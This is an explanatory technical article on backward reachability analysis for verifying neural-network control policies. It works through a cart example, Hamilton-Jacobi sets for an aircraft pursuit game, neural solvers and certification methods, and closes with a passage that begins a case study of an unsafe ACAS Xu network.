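# Backward reachability analysis of learned policies and its reliance on known, deterministic dynamics

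## What a backward reachable set is, with a small worked example

Backward reachability analysis checks whether a system can reach a state it must never be in. An engineer specifies the forbidden outcomes, such as a robot touching a wall, then works out which situations lead there in one step, which situations lead to those, and so on back in time. The result is the backward reachable set, which contains the starting points that lead to a forbidden outcome. If the system never starts inside this set, the forbidden outcome cannot happen. The idea comes from control theory and from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines rather than testing them.

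Neural networks have given engineers a new reason to want such proofs. Rober, Katz and colleagues point out in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) that standard training does not give a neural controller the safety guarantees that designers can normally derive for a classical one. Industry mostly tests neural controllers in many simulated scenarios instead. This scales well, but Akinwande, Katz and colleagues note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) that it cannot yield a formal guarantee, however many scenarios pass.

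### A cart on a short track

Take a cart on a track with a wall at the end. Its *state*, meaning everything that bears on what it does next, consists of a position p from 0 to 5 and a speed v of 0, 1 or 2. That makes 18 states. At each time step a controller picks an *action* a, which is −1 (brake), 0 (hold the speed) or +1 (accelerate). The *dynamics* are the rule f that gives the next state from the current state and action, and here they take two lines:

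v′ = v + a, kept between 0 and 2

p′ = p + v′

The new speed takes effect immediately, and braking at speed 0 or accelerating at speed 2 leaves the speed unchanged. The run ends in a crash if p′ is 6 or more. The crashed outcomes make up the *unsafe set*, U. These dynamics are *deterministic* because each state-action pair has exactly one next state.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule that chooses the action in each state. In practice it is usually a neural network with thousands of fitted numbers. The cart's policy is to accelerate if p is below 4 and brake otherwise. This looks reasonable, since the cart starts braking two positions short of the wall. The policy and dynamics together form the *closed loop*, in which the state s moves to f(s, π(s)), so each state determines the next. The *horizon* is the number of steps the analysis covers.

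In formal verification, such an object is usually called a discrete transition system, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes as a set of states, a set of actions and a list of the permitted moves between states. Model checking, the classical technique for these systems, explores every possible run and either confirms the required property or produces a run that breaks it.

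### From the crash back to the start

The backward calculation begins with pairs of state and action, without regard to the policy:

Q₁ = {(s, a) : f(s, a) ∈ U}

The cart has 54 pairs, and 9 of them crash in one step. Six are at position 5, where any new speed above zero is too much. The other three are at position 4, where the cart hits the wall only if its new speed is 2. To go back further, collect the pairs that lead to a state where some action continues towards the crash:

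Qₖ₊₁ = {(s, a) : (f(s, a), a′) ∈ Qₖ for some action a′}

Now bring in the policy by keeping only the pairs (s, π(s)), the ones it actually chooses. That leaves 18 pairs, one per state. Of the nine that crash at once, the policy chooses a single one, braking at position 5 with speed 2. Since each state now has only one action, the recursion can run on states alone:

P₁ = {s : f(s, π(s)) ∈ U}

Pₖ₊₁ = {s : f(s, π(s)) ∈ Pₖ}

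The set Pₖ contains the states from which this policy crashes in exactly k steps. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) gives the same recursion for neural-network controllers and calls the result a backprojection set.

If we write each state as (position, speed), the cart has P₁ = {(5,2)}. Braking once at that speed still leaves a new speed of 1, which is enough to hit the wall. To arrive at (5,2), the cart must have left position 3 with a new speed of 2. The policy accelerates at position 3, so the cart's speed there could have been 1 or 2, and P₂ = {(3,1), (3,2)}. The state (3,1) has one predecessor, (2,0), and (3,2) has two, (1,1) and (1,2). So P₃ = {(1,1), (1,2), (2,0)}.

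One more step back gives P₄ = {(0,0)}, which leads to (1,1). Nothing leads to (1,2), because the cart would have to come from position −1, and nothing leads to (2,0), because under this policy the cart never stands still that far from the wall. The same reasoning rules out any predecessor of (0,0). So P₅ is empty, and so is every later set, which means that five steps of calculation are enough for every horizon.

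| Position | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | to (1,1); crashes in 4 | to (2,2); safe | to (2,2); safe |
| 1 | to (2,1); safe | to (3,2); crashes in 3 | to (3,2); crashes in 3 |
| 2 | to (3,1); crashes in 3 | to (4,2); safe | to (4,2); safe |
| 3 | to (4,1); safe | to (5,2); crashes in 2 | to (5,2); crashes in 2 |
| 4 | stays at (4,0); safe | to (4,0); safe | to (5,1); safe |
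| 5 | stays at (5,0); safe | to (5,0); safe | crashes in 1 |

Seven of the 18 states fail, and they are not grouped in any obvious region. A cart at rest at position 0 passes through (1,1), (3,2) and (5,2) and crashes on the fourth step. A cart at rest at position 1, closer to the wall, passes through (2,1), (4,2) and (5,1) and stops at (5,0). The second cart stops safely because it lands on position 4, where the policy brakes in time, while the first moves from 3 to 5 at full speed, and the policy then brakes too late to stop it short of the wall.

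A tester could easily miss this, because only positions 0 and 2 of the six starts from rest lead to a crash. Someone who tries three of the six at random has a one in five chance of missing both, as they would by picking 1, 3 and 5. With only 18 states, the tester can run all of them. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) uses the fact that once the policy fixes the action, the backward problem for a given state reduces to following one deterministic trajectory. But each trajectory covers only one starting state, and if position and speed are real numbers, there are infinitely many. The recursion on sets covers them all at once.

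Checking each decision separately would not have helped much either. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which checks whether the policy picks an unsafe action in some state, from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and environment together over time. It describes the step-wise tools as the most mature. On the cart, a step-wise check for immediate crashes flags only the decision to brake at (5,2), where the other two actions crash as well. The actual mistake is accelerating at position 3 when already moving, which happens in every longer failing run. If the policy braked from position 3 onwards, the same backward recursion would find only (5,2).

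### Some actions, all actions, or the policy's own

The state (5,2) is still dangerous after the repair, which suggests that some states are dangerous because of what the policy does there, while others lead to the unsafe set under any policy. The *closed-loop backward reachable set* contains the states from which the given policy leads to the unsafe set. For the cart, these are the seven states in the table. Two other sets do not depend on the policy.

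The *open-loop backward reachable set* contains the states from which some sequence of allowed actions leads to the unsafe set. For the cart, it has 5 states after one step, 11 within two, 17 within three and all 18 within four, so a crash is possible from every state. Computing the set does not require a policy, and Everett and colleagues recommend it when the controller is a black box or does not exist yet. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (2024) uses a similar backward set during learning to identify the states of a grid world from which random exploration might lead to a failure within a few steps.

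The *unavoidable set* contains the states from which every choice of actions ends in the unsafe set. Here it contains only (5,2), because a cart that keeps braking from any of the other 17 states stops in time. So six of the policy's seven failures result from its choice of actions.

For the same unsafe set and horizon, the unavoidable set always lies inside the closed-loop set, and the closed-loop set inside the open-loop set. The second inclusion holds because the policy always picks one of the allowed actions, and *DRIP* (2022), a paper on tighter bounds for neural controllers, describes it as obvious. Rober and colleagues use this inclusion to find the closed-loop set, which is harder to compute. They compute the open-loop set first, because it depends only on the limits on the actions, and then look for the closed-loop set within it.

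The literature uses "backward reachable set" for both extremes, so readers have to check which one an author means. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) defines both. If the target is a goal, the set contains the states that a controller can steer into it, and engineers use it to design the controller. If the target is an obstacle, the set contains the states from which the system cannot avoid it, and engineers use it to verify safety. Confusing the two can make an unsafe policy look safe, because a state outside the second set is only guaranteed to be safe under some policy, which may not be the one in use. For example, a cart at rest at position 0 is outside that set but still crashes under its policy.

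### At one moment, or at any moment up to the horizon

Each of the sets P₁ to P₄ covers one exact number of steps, but a safety claim has to cover all of them. For example, the state (3,1) is not in P₃, but a cart that starts there is already wrecked by step three. The *backward reachable tube* is the union of the backward reachable sets for all times up to the horizon. For the cart under its policy, the tube has six states at a horizon of three and seven at any longer horizon.

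The difference between the set and the tube is greater for systems that can enter the unsafe set and leave it again. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the continuous-time theory, defines the set by where the system is at the end of the period and the tube by whether the system touches the target at any point during it. If an aircraft flies through another's protected airspace and out the other side before the period ends, its starting state is in the tube but not in the set.

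Taking the union of the sets for exact times works for open-loop and closed-loop sets, but for unavoidable sets it can leave out states from which a collision is unavoidable. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) set this out formally in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*. Suppose a vehicle that speeds up enters the obstacle after one second and is out again by the next, while a vehicle that slows down enters after two. Every choice leads to a collision, but there is no single moment at which every choice would have put the vehicle inside the obstacle, so the union misses this state. The analyst therefore has to compute the tube directly, by checking for each state whether every choice hits the obstacle at some time. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, examined eight constructions, covering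 forward and backward sets and tubes. Of these, only the backward tube always gives the right answer when the inputs are chosen to keep the system safe wherever possible.

### When the next state is uncertain

So far the cart has had one next state for every action. If its brakes sometimes failed, a braking cart would have two. Engineers usually model such trouble as a *disturbance*, an unknown influence on the next state that stays within stated bounds. Akinwande and colleagues, for instance, add an unknown term ε to the motion at each step and assume only that it comes from a known set. Write next(s, t) for the set of all states that the system could occupy t steps after s. The question "does s lead to U?" then splits in two:

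may-set = {s : next(s, t) contains at least one state of U}

must-set = {s : next(s, t) lies entirely within U}

The *may-set* contains the states that reach the unsafe set under some disturbance, and the *must-set* contains those that reach it under every disturbance. To prove that a system stays safe, one shows that no starting state lies in the may-set at any time up to the horizon. The must-set is useful when the target is a goal, because the system is certain to reach the goal from any state in the goal's must-set. It also identifies failures that occur under every disturbance. With deterministic dynamics, next(s, t) has a single member, so the two sets are the same.

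An analysis can combine the may/must distinction, which concerns what the environment does, with the open-loop/unavoidable distinction, which concerns what the controller does. Bansal and colleagues treat the combined case as a game between the controller, which steers away from the target, and the disturbance, which pushes towards it. The resulting set contains every state from which the worst disturbance drives the system into the target despite the best possible control. They call it the effective unsafe set, since entering it is as bad as entering the actual unsafe set. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same convention for its tube.

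### Sets that are slightly too large or too small

The cart's sets are exact because its states can be listed. Rober and colleagues consider the exact closed-loop set intractable for a neural policy acting on continuous states, so researchers bound it. An *outer approximation* is guaranteed to contain the true set, and an *inner approximation* to lie within it.

Suppose the analyst can store only boxes, each a range of positions combined with a range of speeds. The true three-step set is {(1,1), (1,2), (2,0)}. The smallest box around it covers positions 1 and 2 at all three speeds, so it also contains three safe states, including (1,0), the start from rest at position 1. An analyst using this box could not certify that start as safe. The largest box inside the true set is {(1,1), (1,2)}. Both of its states lead to a crash, but it omits (2,0), so an analyst who used it to clear starting states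 would wrongly approve (2,0).

The extra states in an outer approximation also carry into the next step back. From the larger box, the recursion finds four states one step earlier, (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) and (1,0), where the true set has one. This growth is partly why long horizons are computationally demanding.

The same logic applies when researchers bound a neural network, often by replacing it with a range of actions that is guaranteed to include the one it would output. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) keeps every state from which some action in the range leads to the target if the target is an obstacle, but only the states from which all actions in the range do if it is a goal. An earlier method by Everett and colleagues produced inner approximations and could show that a controller reaches its goal. Rober and colleagues object that such sets cannot guarantee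 safety because they may miss states that reach an obstacle. They are right, but an inner approximation of the failing states is still a good way to show that a failure is real.

| What the analyst finds, over the whole horizon | What follows |
|---|---|
| No start lies in an outer approximation of the open-loop tube | Every policy is safe from these starts |
| No start lies in an outer approximation of the closed-loop tube (with disturbances, the may-sets) | This policy is safe from these starts |
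| A start lies in an inner approximation of a closed-loop set (with disturbances, a must-set) | This policy fails from that start |
| A start lies in an inner approximation of the unavoidable tube | No policy can save that start |
| A start lies in the closed-loop outer approximation but in no inner one | Nothing yet; the bounds need tightening |

### What the calculation used

Of the cart's eighteen states, seven fail and eleven never do, and no further test could change that. This result depends on five things that are given in the example.

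- Every transition was known. The recursion asks which states lead to a given state, and two lines of arithmetic answered that for all 54 pairs. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the traditional methods need the system's dynamics or a reconstruction of them. Marzari and colleagues list the same assumption among the field's open problems, because real systems drift away from their models.

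- Each pair of state and action had one successor. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, normally starts from a weaker premise, a probability for each possible next state.

- The policy received the full state. It acted on the true position, with no sensor in between. Everett and colleagues allow for noise in their forward analysis, which follows the system onward from its starting states, but in the backward part they assume perfect observation and no noise to keep the notation simple.

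- The policy stayed fixed. It did not go on learning and it had no memory, so the same state always produced the same action. A policy that remembers its past needs that memory counted as part of the state.

- Someone had written down the unsafe set, together with the range of states worth considering. "Position 6 or more" is a test that one can apply to any outcome. The cap on speed did some work as well. Rober and colleagues explain that a target set carries no information about which earlier states are realistic, so the engineer has to supply limits. Without a cap, the cart's backward set would also include a start at position 0 with a speed of 7.

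## Two aircraft on a collision course: Hamilton–Jacobi sets on a grid and in neural networks

The cart's 18 states fit in a table, but an aircraft's position and heading vary continuously, so engineers need another way to store a set of states. A common choice is a function that is negative inside the set and positive outside it. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that for a backward reachable tube this function solves a particular differential equation. They solved the equation on a grid for a game in which one aircraft chases another. The game is now a popular benchmark because it is one of the few nonlinear problems with an almost exact answer to check against.

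### One aircraft chases another

The evader tries to avoid a collision and the pursuer tries to cause one. Both aircraft move in two dimensions at a fixed speed, and each steers by choosing its turn rate, up to a limit. The pursuer represents the worst that the other aircraft could do, so an evader that can escape it can also escape an inattentive pilot.

Two positions and two headings make six variables. However, a collision depends only on where the aircraft are relative to each other, so Mitchell and colleagues fix the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis. This leaves three variables: the pursuer's relative position (x₁, x₂) and its relative heading x₃. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, write the dynamics of the same game as

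dx₁/dt = −vₑ + vₚ cos x₃ + ωₑx₂

dx₂/dt = vₚ sin x₃ − ωₑx₁

dx₃/dt = ωₚ − ωₑ

Here v is a speed, ω is a turning rate, and the subscripts e and p stand for evader and pursuer. The terms ωₑx₂ and ωₑx₁ appear because the axes turn with the evader. Once both pilots have chosen their turning rates, the equations allow only one motion, so the dynamics are deterministic. The model represents all uncertainty about the pursuer as ωₚ, a disturbance that can take any value up to the limit.

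### The worst margin over the horizon

The calculation starts from the *signed distance* to the unsafe set, ℓ(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) − R, where R is the separation at which the aircraft count as colliding. For air traffic control, R is five nautical miles. The smallest value of ℓ during a flight is its worst margin, and the aircraft have collided if it is zero or less.

The *value function* V(x, t) is the smallest margin reached between time t and the end of the horizon T, when the evader steers to make it as large as possible and the pursuer steers to make it as small as possible. In Bansal and Tomlin's version of the game, both vehicles move at 0.75 m/s, R = 0.25 m and the horizon is one second. If the pursuer starts one metre directly behind the evader with the same heading, the evader can fly straight on and the pursuer never gains on it, so V equals the current margin of 0.75 m. If the pursuer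 instead starts one metre ahead and comes straight at the evader, the gap closes at 1.5 m/s and they collide after half a second unless one of them turns. Both can turn in a circle of radius 0.25 m, so it is not obvious whether the evader can get clear in time, and we need the Hamilton–Jacobi equation to find out.

It is easiest to read in discrete time first, where it is a close relative of the cart's recursion:

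V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max over a, min over d of V(f(x, a, d), k+1) }

The last step has V(x, K) = ℓ(x). The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one still to come, whichever is smaller. In continuous time, this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality. The last name is that of Rufus Isaacs, whose work on pursuit games used similar calculations:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

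H = max over ωₑ, min over ωₚ of ∇V · f

The condition at T applies when no time is left, so the present margin is the only one. In H, the gradient ∇V gives the change in the value per unit of each variable, and f gives the speed at which each variable changes. Their product is the rate at which the value changes as the aircraft move, and H is this rate when both steer as well as they can. Adding ∂V/∂t accounts for the decrease in remaining time. The sum is the total rate of change of V along the flight when both aircraft steer this way.

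The other term, ℓ − V, is the present margin minus the worst margin over the horizon. It cannot be negative, because the horizon includes the present. If ℓ − V is positive, the worst moment lies ahead and V stays constant as the aircraft approach it, so the first term is zero. If ℓ − V is zero, the worst moment is now, and V may rise afterwards. Neither term is ever negative and at least one is always zero, which is what the "min" expresses.

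For this game, H has a closed form. Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the components of ∇V and ω̄ for the maximum turning rate,

H = p₁(−vₑ + vₚ cos x₃) + p₂vₚ sin x₃ + ω̄|p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − ω̄|p₃|

The absolute values mean that both sides can do no better than turn at full rate one way or the other. (Bansal and Tomlin print the last two terms with the opposite signs, which would suit an evader who wants the collision.)

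If V(x, 0) is positive, the evader can escape; otherwise even the best evasion ends in a collision before T. The region where V ≤ 0 is therefore the unavoidable tube, computed against the worst pursuer. In the standard theory of such games, the outcome depends only on where the aircraft are at the end, which gives the set rather than the tube. Mitchell and colleagues therefore let the pursuer freeze the game at any moment, and showed that the solution to this modified game is the tube. They also let the pursuer react to the evader's current turning rate, though not to future ones. This may favour the pursuer slightly, so it can make the tube too large but never too small.

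### From every policy to one policy

The tube limits what any policy, including a neural network, can achieve, but as with the cart, a given policy may also fail from starting states outside the tube.

To find the network's own tube, replace the maximum over ωₑ with the turning rate that the policy π actually chooses:

Hπ = min over ωₚ of ∇V · f(x, π(x), ωₚ)

Solving the same inequality with Hπ gives a value function Vπ, and the region where Vπ ≤ 0 is the closed-loop tube. Vπ is never larger than V, because the maximum is taken over a set of choices that includes the policy's. The two values can be far apart, as they are for the cart, whose margin is ℓ = 6 − p. From rest at position 0, the best policy stays put and keeps a margin of 6, so V = 6. The policy in use passes through margins of 5, 3 and 1 before it hits the wall, so Vπ = 0.

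The continuous-time theory requires some smoothness. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026), which gives a recent general version, assumes that a change in the state changes the motion by at most a proportional amount, which ensures that each starting state has exactly one trajectory. A policy whose output is a continuous function built from ReLU units can meet this condition. A policy that jumps between a few fixed commands, as the aircraft collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu does, violates it at every switch, so the discrete-time recursion is the safer choice.

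### How good is the grid?

Mitchell and colleagues compared their computed tube with about 240,000 points they had worked out analytically. The largest error was roughly one grid cell, and the average was under 3% of a cell. They also applied precomputed tubes to about 1,600 examples from the control centre for northern California and Nevada. They treated each pair of aircraft as two games, with a different aircraft as the pursuer in each. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, which is a good result for such a simple model.

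One of these conflicts was between a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and one from Anchorage to Los Angeles. The air traffic controller resolved it by telling the first to descend to 24,000 feet. The game models only horizontal motion, so neither aircraft can escape by descending. A state in the unavoidable tube is therefore unavoidable only with the actions the engineer modeled.

A proof also requires that errors never cause an unsafe state to be labelled safe. Mitchell and colleagues designed their scheme for accuracy and warn that its error can have either sign, so the grid may mislabel unsafe states near the boundary. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) presents a method for computing sound inner approximations of the safe region and tests it on problems with two to five variables, including a three-dimensional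 evasion game.

### What each extra variable costs

With 100 grid points per variable, each new variable multiplies the number of stored values by 100. At 8 bytes per value:

| Variables | Example | Values | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two aircraft, relative coordinates | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 5 | One car with speed and steering angle | 10¹⁰ | 80 gigabytes |
| 6 | Two aircraft, separate coordinates | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
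| 9 | Three aircraft, separate coordinates | 10¹⁸ | 8 million terabytes |

*HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) uses the six-variable case, which is the same game as in the first row, to explain why grids fail. Switching to relative coordinates reduced the memory by a factor of a million, but that only works if the collision depends on relative position alone.

Doubling the horizon doubles the number of sweeps over the grid, because each sweep moves the solution back by one small time step. It needs no extra memory if the analyst keeps only the latest values. In the pursuit game, the tube eventually stops growing and the analyst can stop sweeping, as happened with the cart when P₅ was empty. Refining the grid adds more computation, since halving the spacing in three dimensions multiplies the running time by at least eight.

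In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could explore systems of up to three variables interactively, but systems with four or five were slow. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* puts the practical limit at six variables. Although most systems do not split cleanly, some larger ones can be divided into overlapping subsystems that an analyst can solve separately. Bansal and colleagues report using this method to obtain exact sets for a ten-variable quadrotor.

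### Training a network on the equation

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value. The correct values aren't available for training, so Bansal and Tomlin check the network against the inequality instead. They pick random states and times, compute the inequality's left-hand side from the network's output and derivatives, and adjust the network to bring the result, called the *residual*, towards zero.

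A zero residual does not guarantee the right answer. If the network output −1 everywhere, both derivatives would vanish and ℓ − V would be positive, so the residual would be zero even though every state would count as unsafe. The loss therefore has a second term that penalizes differences between the network's output and ℓ at time T. Like backward reachability itself, training starts at T and gradually extends to earlier times, because the values at earlier times depend on the later ones being right. In the three-variable game, the network trains at T for 10,000 iterations, and the sampled times extend backward over the next 100,000.

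The network uses sine functions in place of the usual ReLU units. The residual depends on the network's gradient, and a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges. When Bansal and Tomlin tried ReLU and two other standard units, the mean squared error was about ten times higher.

| Problem | Variables | Training time | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
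| Two vehicles, relative coordinates | 3 | 16 hours | mean squared error 1.9 × 10⁻⁴; 0.43% error in the tube's volume |
| Two vehicles, separate coordinates | 6 | 17 hours | mean squared error 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two evaders, one pursuer | 9 | 20 hours | example trajectories |
| Two cars passing a stranded one | 10 | 25 hours | example trajectories |

A grid would need a million times more values for the second row than for the first, but the game is the same, and its tube is no more complicated in six variables than in three. Bansal and Tomlin conclude that the computation needed for training depends on the complexity of the tube, and they do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general.

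The nine-variable game is a better reason to use such a solver. The usual shortcut computes a tube for each pair of aircraft and takes the union. This misses starting states from which each evader could escape the pursuer if it were alone, but the pursuer can drive the two evaders into each other. DeepReach found such states, and the evaders did collide in a simulation from one of them. There was no exact solution to compare against, so we don't know how many such states DeepReach missed.

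### The solvers of 2026

DeepReach needs accurate gradients everywhere, and these are hard to learn when the horizon is long or the tube has sharp edges. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, avoid gradients by going back to the discrete-time recursion. The formula for H shows that the best action is usually an extreme one, so for each control they simulate one step at its maximum and one at its minimum, and keep whichever leads to the better learned value. They choose the disturbance the same way, but keep whichever leads to the worse value. They train a second network to imitate these choices. They also divide the horizon into windows, train the last window first, freeze it, and use it as the end condition for the one before.

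They compared the method with DeepReachMPC, a successor to DeepReach that adds training labels from optimised simulations.

| Test | Variables | Feng and colleagues | DeepReachMPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars at a narrow passage, 8 seconds: successful runs | 10 | 99.7% | 2.5% |
| Quadrotor and gate: successful runs from random states | 13 | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Publisher–subscriber network: failing states labelled as successes | 40 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
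| The same network, larger | 80 | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The quadrotor's 4.8% is less bad than it sounds, because gravity makes most random starts fail whatever the controller does. The 80-variable result is not very impressive for its size, because the system breaks down into simple parts, so its true solution is available for comparison, and the older method does about as well. The ten-variable passage is stronger evidence. It requires one car to yield early in an eight-second encounter, which DeepReachMPC almost never managed.

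The passage also shows that an error rate can mislead. Feng and colleagues report a false-safe rate of 100% for their own method there. The rate is the share of failing states that the network called safe. Every test start was survivable, so all 286 failures in 100,000 runs counted as errors and no run could lower the rate.

Long horizons remain more of a problem for these solvers than for a grid. When Feng and colleagues cut the time step from 0.125 to 0.025 seconds, the success rate fell from 99.99% to 82%. Smaller steps should track the physics better, but the same eight seconds take five times as many steps, and errors in each step carry back to the one before it. Restricting the controller to extreme actions adds another error, but it shrinks with the time step and, without an adversary, only makes the result more cautious.

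Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, deal with the same inherited errors mathematically. Training a network on its own estimates is most reliable when each update is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks any error by at least a fixed factor. The recursion for V does not do this. Researchers usually fix that by discounting the future, which changes the answer. Lee and colleagues instead discretise time and space with separate steps, Δt and Δs, and obtain

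V(x, t) = min{ ℓ(x), (1 − c) V(x, t + Δt) + c · max over a of V(x + f(x, a)Δs, t) }

where c = Δt/(Δt + Δs). Since c is below one, each update shrinks errors in the current time slice by that factor. They prove that the exact scheme converges to the true value function as both steps go to zero. The network adds its own error on top, so their training targets take the lower of two estimates to avoid calling unsafe states safe. In tests with up to 40 variables, false-safe rates were comparable to those of DeepReach-style methods, while the boundary of the tube was more accurate in the two systems where they evaluated it.

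Errors matter most at the boundary, but random sampling rarely reaches it. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate extra training data there. The method finds points where a trajectory would just graze the edge of the safe region and integrates the equations of motion backward from them. For a racing car, this made DeepReach converge faster and reduced failures.

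Molu and colleagues avoid both grids and trained networks by adding a little artificial smoothing to the equation and transforming it into a series of heat equations, whose solution at any point is an average over random samples. Memory use grows with the number of samples times the number of variables. In two-player games, the relative error against grid solutions was between 0.03 and 0.20, which is large for a safety boundary. The transformation is exact only for a special form of H, and they acknowledge that the iteration generally converges to something other than the smoothed equation's true solution. For their 45-variable rocket game, they report that the iteration converged almost perfectly, which doesn't show how close the result came to the real tube.

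All these solvers need f, either as a formula or as a simulator they can query. Researchers have also learned value functions from recorded experience without a model, and from camera images, but in those cases the transitions are not given.

### Getting a guarantee back

A learned tube can include safe states or miss unsafe ones, and Bansal and Tomlin say that prediction errors make theoretical guarantees difficult. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, recover part of the guarantee by testing the value function against the policy it produces. They simulate the policy from many random starting states that the network labels safe. If any simulations crash, they find the highest learned value among those starting states, δ, and trust only states with values above it. They repeat this until no simulation in a batch crashes.

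If δ were the true maximum over all crashing states, every remaining state would be safe under that policy. Sampling gives a weaker result. If each batch contains at least

N = (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

starts and the procedure ends with a clean batch, then with confidence 1 − β at most a fraction ε of the remaining region is unsafe. The number of variables does not appear in the formula. For a car avoiding a circle of radius 0.25 m, Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained DeepReach and asked for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. This required 75,683 starts per batch, and the procedure ended after four rounds with δ = 0.37. The poorly trained network was still usable, but only for states to which it gave a margin larger than the obstacle's own radius.

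The guarantee concerns volume, but real systems do not start at random. If aircraft always arrive through a corridor that makes up 0.05% of the region, the whole corridor could be unsafe without violating the bound. Feng and colleagues' results show this in practice. The later version of the test they use, with ε = 0.01, certifies the entire region of ordinary traffic starts at the narrow passage, including the starts that led to those 286 failures. On the quadrotor, it certifies 3.65% of the state space for their method and none for the two methods they compared it with.

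The test also relies on determinism, which allows one simulation to show whether a starting state leads to a collision. If one aircraft is pursuing the other, avoiding a collision in one simulation does not rule out that a better pursuit strategy would cause one.

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, aim for a proof that covers every state. They fix a policy and train a function C that should be zero or less on a safe region, the opposite sign convention to V. A solver then checks two conditions:

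- if C(x) ≤ 0, then x is not in the unsafe set;
- if C(x) ≤ 0, then C(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0.

The second condition means that the policy never leaves the region in one step, so the proof holds for any number of steps. Because the team represents the certificate and the closed loop as neural networks, the solver can turn the conditions into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It either finds a violating state, proves that there is none, or stops without an answer. The search takes a lot of computation, so Clement and colleagues first map out the regions where violations are likely and retrain on samples from them. This shortened certification on all their benchmarks and generally enlarged the certified region.

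They then used a certificate to override unsafe commands on a small racing car and recorded no safety violations on a real track. However, the proof applies to a neural network that approximates the car's dynamics, and it holds for the car only if the two match exactly throughout the certified region. A network fitted to samples will almost never match exactly, so the track results are only experimental evidence of the real car's safety.

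## An aircraft collision-avoidance network found unsafe by working backward

Real collision-avoidance equipment follows a fixed policy, unlike the evader in the pursuit game, which steers optimally. A popular test case for verifying such policies is ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, the *intruder*, and once a second issues one of five advisories to the aircraft that carries it, the *ownship*: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from the possible collisions and found that a neural-network version of an early prototype can steer the ownship into an intruder that flies straight.

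### A table turned into 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a table. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which an action can lead to several next states with given probabilities, and computed a score for each advisory at every point on a grid of states. The table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and thinning out the grid reduced it to just over 2 GB, which was still too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space.

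The final design has 45 small ReLU networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory acts as the policy's memory, so a backward search has to treat it as part of the state.

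In 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. Formal verification of the networks has mostly checked single decisions, an approach that *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls open-loop verification. One standard property requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses ACAS Xu in this way, with ten properties and 186 test instances. As with the cart, a series of decisions that each pass every such check can still lead to a collision.

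### A favourable test

Bak and Tran made the encounter as easy as they reasonably could:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed of up to 1,200 ft/s.
- The ownship keeps a constant speed between 100 and 1,200 ft/s.
- It follows every advisory at once and exactly, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one, and flying straight when clear of conflict.
- The sensors are perfect.
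- The aircraft either stay at the same altitude or lose vertical separation at a known moment.

An encounter starts with the intruder just outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles). Bak and Tran check once a second for a collision, which they define as a horizontal distance below 500 feet when τ is zero.

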